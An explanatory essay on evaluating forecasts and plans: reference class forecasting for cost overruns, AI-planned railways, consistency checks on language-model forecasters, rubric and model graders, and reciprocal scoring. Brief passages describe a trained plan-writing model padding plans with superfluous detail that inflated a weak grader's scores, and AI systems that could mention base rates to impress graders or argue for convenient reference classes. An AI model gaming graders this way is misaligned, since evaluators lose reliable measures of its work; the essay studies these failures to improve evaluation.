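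*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most favourable evidence from real budgets. It covers 107 large transport projects, 39 in the UK and 68 in the United States. The UK projects had used reference class forecasting and overran by 5% on average. The average had been 38% before the government adopted the method.

That comparison is less reliable than it seems. The records of the earlier projects no longer existed, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 study of 50 large public procurements of many kinds. But 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which overrun less than most other kinds of project. The 202 British roads in the Department for Transport's class overran by only 20% on average. Park also left out cancelled and unfinished projects, which probably include some of the worst.

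Park measured overruns against budgets that included contingencies. Suppose a road has a raw estimate of £100 million and ends up costing £138 million. If the government approves £100 million, the overrun is 38%. If it approves £131 million, the overrun is 5%, but the road costs just as much. The method is meant to produce realistic budgets, which are valuable to a finance ministry. But a smaller overrun doesn't show that anyone built the roads more cheaply, or that a well-chosen reference class did better than adding 30% to every estimate would have done.

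The correction also did not make individual budgets precise. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. An uplift moves the centre of the estimates closer to the truth but leaves most of the uncertainty about each project.

The American projects are a useful comparison because their planners didn't use the method. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up a project's cost thousands of times with randomly chosen values for its uncertain parts. Their budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time but were sufficient only 53% of the time (p = 0.002). The British budgets were meant to be sufficient 50% of the time and were sufficient 62% of the time. With 39 projects, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 10% of the time, so the British budgets may have been about right. When Park raised the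 British budgets to the American target of 70%, the difference between the two countries' average overruns was significant for all projects (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09).

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used completed projects to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which predicts a project's final cost from its spending and progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time, but only when the class closely resembled the project. The best class consisted of projects by the same company. Later accounts disagree about how many projects the test covered. The Department for Transport's report describes a set of 56 construction projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues describe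 one project.

A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey derived uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made the estimates more accurate, particularly the rough ones that planners make before the design is finished. Tests like these can show that a correction would have helped, but not how planners behave once they know someone will correct their figures.

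Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on correcting forecasts by the record of similar projects and found substantial support for the method, along with several disappointing results. The Icelandic road authority's estimates were already good enough that one researcher saw no urgent reason to change them. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the correction would have prevented some bad dams but also some that turned out to be worth building. Combining the method with other forecasts often improved accuracy, though most of the studies showing this covered only a few projects. The reviewers also want more evidence on whether projects stay within budgets that the method has raised or just spend the extra money.

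### Edinburgh and Denmark

Edinburgh's tram was the first project assessed with the British uplifts. In October 2004, the engineering firm Arup reviewed the promoters' plan for one of the lines, which added a 25% allowance to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. According to the uplifts, a budget of £357 million had a 50% chance of being enough, and one of £400 million had an 80% chance. Arup concluded that the promoters were optimistic.

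According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the planners then classified the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road schemes. This gave them an uplift of 44%, which they reduced to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. By 2006 they had replaced the uplift with a simulation of their own, and by 2007 they were 90% sure that an allowance of 15% would be enough. In the government's rail data, that level of certainty required an allowance of 68%.

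The planners justified this by saying their allowance was larger than the official method required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier redid the calculation with the planners' December 2007 figures and found that the official method required £72.6 million, while the planners had allowed £51.6 million.

The tram's final overrun was 52% in real terms. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives the original budget as £545 million and reports a public inquiry's estimate that a shorter line had cost £835.7 million. An uplift of 57%, the official figure for 80% certainty, would have just covered the overrun, though probably not the cost of building the whole line. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (2023) explains that the inquiry recommended allowing for optimism bias in future light-rail business cases. Flyvbjerg was judging a case in which planners had set his own method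 aside, and one project is a poor test of any distribution. But the case shows how a planner can undo the correction by choosing a convenient reference class and then reducing the uplift for precautions that haven't yet worked. An AI system can argue persuasively for both, so the evaluator should choose the class and decide on any reductions.

Denmark's programme to replace all its railway signals went badly even though planners used reference class forecasting. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes how the rail agency used the method to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, which parliament approved in January 2009. Less than nine years later, the agency expected to spend its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than it had promised. Themsen concludes that the method didn't produce an accurate estimate,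 and argues that it can't remove bias because the people and tools that produce an estimate always shape it.

One failure can't refute a probabilistic method, since a fifth of budgets set at 80% certainty should turn out too small. Spending a reserve isn't a failure either, because reserves exist to be spent when things go wrong. The reduced ambitions are more troubling, because if an agency keeps within its budget by building less, its cost record will make the project look more successful than it was. Anyone who later puts that project in a reference class will derive an uplift that is too low, unless they compare what the agency promised with what it delivered.

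### Bias or honest error

Researchers disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg thinks the main cause is bias, mostly optimism and sometimes deliberate underestimation. If poor data and imperfect models were to blame, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and they should improve as methods do. But Flyvbjerg and Bester found that costs exceeded estimates on average for all eight types of investment they studied, and that the errors didn't shrink over 86 years of data.

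Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and their colleagues put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of what anyone can foresee. Cantarelli and colleagues summarize their case. The original evidence for optimism came from laboratory experiments on individuals, but teams estimate the cost of large projects and may correct one another. Some studies have found estimators who were too pessimistic. Costs also rise after approval because clients change the design, materials become more expensive or technical problems emerge. In this view, adding a percentage from past projects deals with the effects of overruns and ignores their causes. Ika, Love and Jeffrey Pinto argued in 2022 that bias and error both matter. (Pinto is also one of the review's authors, and Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg.)

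Flyvbjerg and Bester's average overruns don't settle whether planners systematically underestimate costs. A project can cost three times its estimate but can't cost less than nothing, so the average overrun will usually be positive even when planners get the typical cost right. The median is better evidence. If planners had chosen estimates with even odds of being exceeded, about half of projects would have gone over, but about seven in ten of the Department for Transport's 355 railways did, which is far too many to be luck.

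The median cost overrun of 19% across the 355 railways doesn't prove that the planners were biased, because the Department for Transport's figures leave out any contingency they had allowed. The department's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* warns that an optimism bias of 20% doesn't mean planners under-forecast costs by 20%. In the research it describes, costs rose by only 7% on average once existing uplifts and contingencies were included. If the planners of the 355 railways typically allowed 10% for contingency, the median overrun would shrink to about 8%.

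Selection could explain some of the remaining cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that if governments mainly build the projects that look good on paper, the finished ones will tend to be those whose planners underestimated costs, even if planners as a whole are unbiased.

A department correcting a human planner's estimate doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The same uplift works as long as future projects go wrong about as often and as badly as past ones, but the cause matters when the planner changes.

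### When the planner is an AI

An AI without human optimism might deserve a smaller uplift if that optimism causes most overruns, but not if bad ground and design changes do, because those will affect a railway planned by an AI just as much. Flyvbjerg's rule for human planners seems right for AI as well. Planners may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the planners in the class, and should use a higher one if the evidence suggests they are worse. A new AI system has no record of finished railways, so its estimates should start with the full human uplift.

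Some possible errors are specific to AI. The system may have read about reference class forecasting and already applied it without saying so. Suppose its £2.0 billion estimate is a base cost of £1.43 billion plus the old uplift of 40%. Adding 60% to that estimate would give £3.20 billion, but the correct figure is £2.29 billion, which is the base cost plus 60%. The evaluator should ask the system for an itemized base cost with no allowance for risk and, separately, for its own range for the final cost.

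An AI's ability to produce many detailed plans quickly also makes the selection problem worse. Suppose the department asks for 20 different routes, all of which would cost £2.0 billion. The system's estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10%. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about £1.63 billion, so the department will choose that route and overrun by about 23%, even though the system is unbiased. Human planners can cause the same problem, but they rarely have time to estimate 20 routes in detail. A fresh estimate of the chosen route would remove this error if the second estimator's mistakes were independent of the first's.

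An AI's mistakes may also be less independent of one another than those of human planners. If one system plans 30 railways and underestimates the price of tunnelling, all 30 could overrun together. A department that relied on savings from some projects to pay for overruns on others would then have no savings. For the same reason, an evaluator could learn much less from 30 finished plans by one system than from 30 by different teams.

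There is a quick way to carry the human record over to an AI. The evaluator gives the system the design documents for projects that human planners have recently costed, without their figures, and compares the two sets of estimates:

AI's expected overrun = (1 + human overrun) ÷ (AI estimate ÷ human estimate) − 1

If the AI's base cost estimates are typically 15% higher than human estimates, a 19% overrun on the human estimates corresponds to an overrun of about 3% on the AI's (1.19 ÷ 1.15 − 1). This correction takes weeks instead of decades because nobody has to wait for the railways to be built. It assumes that the new projects will overrun as much as those in the class, and that the AI's estimates are higher by a fairly steady proportion. It adjusts the average level of the AI's estimates but can't show whether the AI is any better at telling expensive projects from cheap ones.

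An evaluator needs final costs to check the system's cost estimates. One source is finished projects, for which the system can estimate the cost from the original documents if it hasn't already seen the result. Cantarelli and colleagues report a 2022 study of offshore oil and gas projects in which machine-learning models trained on reference class data did significantly better than the reference class alone. Those models were fitted to records of past projects, so their success is weak evidence about a language model that writes a plan and estimates its cost.

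The other source is the system's own plans. For each plan that a client adopts, the evaluator should record the base cost, price level, planned scope and system version, then add the final cost when the work is complete. Station repairs or small road schemes could produce 20 or 30 results within a few years, while railways would take too long. From these results, the evaluator would learn more about how the system tends to price labour and materials than about how well it can predict problems in a ten-year project.

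The first results will probably make the system's plans look better than they are, because projects that go smoothly tend to finish first. If the system planned 30 repairs and 12 are complete after a year, the other 18 are likely to include most of the troubled ones. The evaluator should wait until all 30 are finished, or at least treat the amount already spent on each unfinished repair as a minimum for its final cost.

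The system's record can then gradually replace the human one. A simple method is to average the logarithms of final cost ÷ estimated cost, and to count the human class as if it were a fixed number of the system's own projects:

Combined average = (k × human average + n × AI average) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of finished AI plans and k is the weight of the human class, which the evaluator should choose before seeing any results. Suppose k is 20, the typical human overrun is 19% and the system's first ten comparable projects typically overran by 5%. The combined figure is 14%, which would give the imaginary railway an even chance of costing more than £2.28 billion. After 60 projects with the same typical overrun of 5%, the combined figure would be 8%. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which combining a reference class with a model's forecast in a similar way gave a smaller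 error than using either alone, though the study used simulated decisions rather than real projects.

The uplift for 80% certainty should change much more slowly, because it depends on the worst fifth of projects, and ten finished plans would include only about two of those.

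## Checking the forecast's logic and grading its reasoning

A record of finished plans takes years to build, but an evaluator can examine the system's answers immediately. If its answers to related questions contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, whatever happens later. The evaluator can also ask experts or other AI models to grade the reasoning, though such grades have a mixed record of predicting results.

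### Questions whose answers must fit together

In a consistency check, the evaluator asks several logically related questions and tests whether the answers obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such rules. Five of them are particularly useful for long-range questions. The last column gives answers about nuclear testing that would break each one:

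| Rule | Requirement | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 12% that a new country tests by 2036, 98% that none does |
| Nested events | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 14% by 2031, 12% by 2036 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 10% that a country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 11% that one leaves and a new country tests |
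| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 10% that a country leaves, 40% for a test if one does, 7% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 30% for an American test, 20% for a new country's test if that happens, 11% if it doesn't, 12% overall |

The numbers in the last row, except the 30%, are the imaginary system's earlier answers. They are consistent only if the chance of an American test is about 11%. If the system puts that chance at 30% when asked separately, its overall forecast should be 13.7%. Each of the four figures looks reasonable alone, and the check can't show which one to change.

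The rule for nested events applies to quantities too. The system gave a 60% chance that the railway will cost less than £2.2 billion, so it can't consistently give a 55% chance that the cost will be less than £2.5 billion.

### What a ten-year forecast implies about shorter periods

Suppose an event has the same probability f in each year, as long as it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens within T years is

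1 − (1 − f)^T

At a constant yearly risk, a 12% chance over ten years therefore implies 6.2% over the first five.

Now suppose the system gives 10% for a test by the end of 2031 and 12% for one by the end of 2036. This passes the check for nested events, since the later deadline has the higher probability. But if no new country has tested by the end of 2031, the chance of a test in the next five years is only

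1 − 0.88 ÷ 0.90 = 2.2%

The yearly risk would have to fall from about 2.1% in the first five years to 0.45% in the next five. If it stayed at about 2.1%, the ten-year figure would be 19%.

A sharp fall is possible, for example if one country will decide within five years whether to test and hardly any others are interested. If the system can't produce a reason like this, it may have assigned each question a fairly small probability without much regard for the deadline.

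Uncertainty about the yearly risk can partly explain why a forecast falls from one period to the next, because each year without the event is evidence that the risk is low. If the system assigns equal probability to yearly risks of 0.2% and 3.8%, it should forecast 9.3% for the first five years and, if the event hasn't happened by then, 8.5% for the next five. That is a much smaller fall than from 10% to 2.2%.

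### Pricing a contradiction

Small contradictions are common, so evaluators need a way to measure them. They usually treat each probability as the price of a bet. Suppose a system gives a 14% chance of a test by 2031 and a 12% chance of one by 2036, and has to buy and sell contracts at those prices, each paying £1 if a test occurs by its date. A bettor sells it the 2031 contract for 14p and buys the 2036 contract for 12p, which leaves the bettor 2p ahead. If a test occurs by 2031, the two £1 payments cancel out. If the first test comes between 2032 and 2036, the bettor collects another £1. If there is no test by 2036, neither contract pays. The bettor makes at least 2p in every case.

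A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to make a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts break the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per £1 of bets, which here is 1p. This matches the smallest correction that removes the contradiction, which is to move each forecast by one percentage point, to 13%.

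Paleka and colleagues use logarithmic scores instead. Suppose the system gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, and a consistent rival answers r and 1 − r. The rival's improvement over the system, added up over the two questions, is ln(r² ÷ (p(1 − q))) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)² ÷ ((1 − p)q)) if it doesn't. The rival can guarantee the most by choosing the r that makes these equal, and the guaranteed improvement is then

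Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the system gives 12% for a test and 98% for no test, the rival should answer 5% and 95%, which beats the system's combined score by 0.045 whether or not the test happens. Answers of 50% and 60% also add up to 110%, but that violation is only 0.010, because the measure, like the logarithmic score, is stricter near 0 and 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is at least 0.01.

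The rival is guaranteed a better score only on the two questions combined. Its 5% isn't necessarily a better forecast of a nuclear test, because if a new country does test, the system's 12% will score better on that question.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models on two sets of questions that had resolved by August 2024, one from forecasting platforms and the other from news articles. The table gives the correlation between each model's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

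| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy, while negation checks correlated with it in opposite directions on the two sets. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so checking all ten rules was only slightly more informative than setting an exam. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested a limited selection of models.

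Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in a narrower test. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, one question at a time, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2p to 20p per £1 of bets, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.)

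The way an evaluator asks questions strongly affects how consistent a model's answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to one model together, its contradictions almost disappeared. An evaluator should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because answers given together mainly show that the system can make a list of numbers add up. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning that their phone battery was at 70%, made the same model less consistent. Its consistency fell further when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

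Earlier evidence was more favourable to the models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled nested and mutually exclusive prediction markets correctly. But models that pass these simple checks may still fail harder ones. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when they added questions linking two stocks or several days.

All the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months or days. For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions resolving by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. GPT-4o, the only model they ran on this set, failed 66% of the conditional checks, 49% of the negation checks and 7% of the checks on nested events. Results from one model can't show whether more consistent models will be more accurate,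 but an evaluator could collect forecasts from several models now and compare their consistency with their accuracy in 2028.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked one model about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7p and 0.8p per £1 for all three, compared with 0.2p for the next day. Because each question covered only one day, they don't test whether a model can add up risks over a decade.

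### Consistent but wrong

A system that gives 6% for a test by 2031 and 12% by 2036 passes every consistency check on those two questions. So does a system that gives 37% and 60%, though the two forecasts can't both be right. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly consistent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% passes the negation and expected evidence checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, which may be one reason that check was a better guide to accuracy.

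Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's answers to remove contradictions. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues improved both the accuracy and the consistency of forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a small model on past outcomes to revise a forecasting system's answers to a group of related questions, given those answers and the reasoning behind them. On recent ForecastBench questions, this reduced the average Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

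Two simpler methods eliminated every contradiction. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model without special training to reconcile them worsened the score by 4.0%. An evaluator who looked only at consistency would have ranked both above the more accurate method.

The effect seems to be more reliable in the other direction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made it more consistent, though the training didn't aim at this. A contradiction is a good reason to ask the system for an explanation, but passing the consistency checks is only a weak reason to trust it, especially if its developer trained it to pass them.

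### How graders use a rubric

A consistency check can reveal a contradiction in the railway plan's cost forecasts, but it can't show whether the route makes sense. Someone has to read the plan to judge that. A rubric, a list of criteria with a rule for scoring them, makes different readers' grades easier to compare.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, built rubrics for research plans automatically. A language model read a published paper, described the problem its authors had faced, and listed features that any good plan for solving it would need. After filtering, each problem had ten criteria. A grading model then looked for the part of a new plan that dealt with each criterion and checked it against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and not wasting effort. A criterion counted as satisfied only if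 the grader found no violations:

Score = criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria

A rubric for the railway might check whether the plan gives a base cost without contingency, names the landowners it depends on, and compares the line with improving an existing one. The criteria shouldn't favour a particular route. *Idea2Plan* (2025) points out that a single research idea can lead to several equally sound plans, so its rubrics check whether a plan deals with the main design choices.

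Goel and colleagues used their scores to train a model to write better plans. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's on 100 research problems. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be necessary for a good plan. But they usually found the trained model's plans less feasible and slightly less clear.

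The model's own grader was also easy to satisfy. Its scores kept rising as training continued, but a stronger grader's scores stopped improving. Later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. In another test, summaries of the solutions in the published papers satisfied only 24% of the criteria, while a small trained model's plans satisfied 30%. The summaries scored badly because they were vague and left out important details, even though they described completed research.

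Model graders also often disagree with experts. A panel of three leading models agreed with experts only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.33 between one model's scores for grant proposals and experts' scores when the model read titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text.

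In *PaperGym* (2026), each of four grading models gave similar scores when it graded the same work again, but stronger models were stricter. A plan's score can therefore fall because the evaluator switched to a better grader. *IdeaScientist* (2026) lists other known faults of AI graders, including a preference for their own output and for certain writing styles. An evaluator should use the same graders for every plan, preferably excluding any model that wrote one of the plans.

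### Whether good reasoning goes with good forecasts

Goel and colleagues never carried out the plans, so the grades measure only what graders like. Forecasting tournaments offer a better test because many forecasters explain their answers and the outcomes later become known.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined 55,463 explanations from a 2011–2015 tournament. They listed 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying, and had GPT-4o score how clearly each one appeared. They then combined the scores statistically, giving more weight to patterns that had accompanied accurate forecasts.

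The combined grade correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The lower figure is partly due to luck, which largely averages out over many questions. Forecasts that showed extreme confidence or neglected similar past cases tended to be less accurate. A separate set of forecasts, made after GPT-4o's training data ended, gave similar correlations of 0.16 and 0.46.

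In a sample of 5,190 explanations from the tournament, human ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the combined grade. The graders favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of a single forecast in the full set. On the separate set of forecasts, however, human ratings of single explanations were about as informative as the combined grade.

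The grades were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine groups by grade, the average Brier score, measured against other forecasters' answers, improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.02 within the top three groups. An evaluator could reasonably use such a grade to reject the worst explanations, but shouldn't choose between two good ones based on a small difference in grade.

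People wrote these explanations, and the questions were open for weeks or months. Nobody has shown that the grades work for an AI's explanation of a ten-year forecast. An AI system can easily mention base rates and counterarguments in every answer, especially if its training rewarded it for impressing graders.

### What happened when researchers carried out the plans

The best evidence on grading plans comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* tested whether the AI ideas would still look better after someone had tried them.

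In the study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

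| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the experiments | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure (p = 0.003 for effectiveness), which is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas that difference could easily be luck, so the study is weak evidence that they were worse.

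An idea's overall score before the experiments hardly predicted its score afterward. The correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, a modest positive relationship is still possible.

Reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas also proposed large studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests. Leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusions.

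Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study can't show how well ideas from current systems would perform. Its evidence about graders is less outdated, because the misleading early scores came from human experts. They were judging three-month projects in their own field, which should be easier than judging a railway that will take ten years to build.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) reports a similar problem with an AI grader. Jiang had a language model generate 200 research ideas using papers published before June 2023, then searched 27,589 later papers for similar work. An idea scored well if it closely resembled a paper that had many citations or appeared at a leading conference. The model's ideas scored 2.5 times as high when it could search the earlier literature as when it couldn't. The AI grader, however, rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

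Among the ideas based on a literature search, those the grader rated more novel scored lower (a correlation of −0.29). The scoring method partly explains this, because a truly original idea is less likely to resemble a published paper. The model's training data also extended to December 2023, so it may have included some of the later papers. The grader's failure to separate the two sets is stronger evidence against it than the negative correlation.

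### Training graders on results

Graders can do better if they learn from the results of earlier plans. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts and language models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. Groups of five experts, voting by majority, were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Leading models of the time were also close to chance on a larger set of 1,585 pairs. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of the larger set and 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs.

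The training worked only when the model learned to answer directly. Training it to write out its reasoning first left it at 48%, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor. A grader that predicts results well may therefore be unable to explain its predictions, and a transport department would find it hard to reject a plan based on an unexplained prediction.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that records of past experiments helped models predict new ones. Within the same research setting, the records raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of proposed changes by 0.27. Adding them could help more than switching models or allowing more time for reasoning.

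Railways produce far fewer results than AI experiments, but the transport department could still test its graders on finished railways. It could remove the names and dates from 30 original business cases, have the graders score them, and compare the scores with the actual overruns. With 30 projects, it couldn't confidently distinguish a correlation below about 0.36 from chance. It would also have to check that an AI grader hadn't recognized the railways from the remaining details.

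## Scoring a forecast against other forecasts and later ones

A transport department can test its graders on completed railways, but there is no comparable set of completed decades for testing graders of nuclear forecasts. An evaluator can, however, collect other forecasts of the same event within weeks. If a panel of proven forecasters gives a 20% chance of a nuclear test by a new country, the squared difference between that forecast and the imaginary system's 12% can serve as a provisional score: (0.12 − 0.20)² = 0.0064.

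This distance equals the avoidable part of the system's expected Brier score if the panel is right, but it can penalize the better forecaster if the panel is wrong. If the true probability is 12%, for example, the system still scores 0.0064, while a rival that copied the panel gets a perfect 0. The best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short questions, so an evaluator can't assume that a human panel is more accurate.

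### Two teams that predict each other

Panel members also need a reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve for ten years. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to give them one. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to be careful and well informed should research the question just as carefully and report what they conclude.

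Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say 500 million, nobody can do better by changing only their own answer, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if they all say 100 million or all say 0.

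To rule out the lazy equilibria, the researchers assume that Anna always does the serious modelling. They also assume that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does it, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million.

This argument doesn't cover the case where Bob and Charlie both say 0 while Anna says 500 million. Neither can win by being the only one to switch, so neither has a reason to. The practical version, with two teams, also needs more than one person who does the work, as Anna does. If eleven people in a team of twelve give the lazy answer, the median is the lazy answer. The organizer therefore has to recruit teams in which most members will do the work.

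Forecasters may also hold back what they know. Someone who finds a revealing article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. For a team of 12, it is 28%. Forecasters might also copy a bias they expect the other team to have, or secretly agree on answers with a friend there. The researchers suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges grade the written reasoning.

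### What the two studies found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned these people to compete for prizes under different rules. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

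| Group | People | Prizes for | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Nothing (drawn by lot) | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as those who tried to match the outcome (p = 0.40), and more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001). On another measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast rather than just its midpoint, those who tried to match the outcome did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group (p = 0.03).

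The scoring in this study wasn't really reciprocal, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcome and didn't have to predict anyone else's answers. The study is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match an accurate panel as to match the actual outcome. It doesn't show that two teams scored only against each other will forecast accurately, and its horizon was less than four weeks.

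Two teams did predict each other's forecasts in the researchers' other study, in summer 2020. Each had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. The teams' rankings of the 13 options by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83.

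The forecasters thought that a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths in 2020, more than 40,000. Among the single policies, the stay-at-home order ranked highest and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked lowest. Nobody can score these answers against outcomes. Later research supported some of them, such as the low ranking for a ban on large gatherings, but often found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

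The forecasts of deaths without a new policy can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the estimated benefit of the best bundle. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by late September. They hadn't ruled out the actual figure for 2020, since their 95th percentile was 450,000, and they may still have ranked the policies correctly. But a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would presumably have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

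### Rewarding answers that others didn't expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, doesn't pay people simply for agreeing. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

Answer's score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

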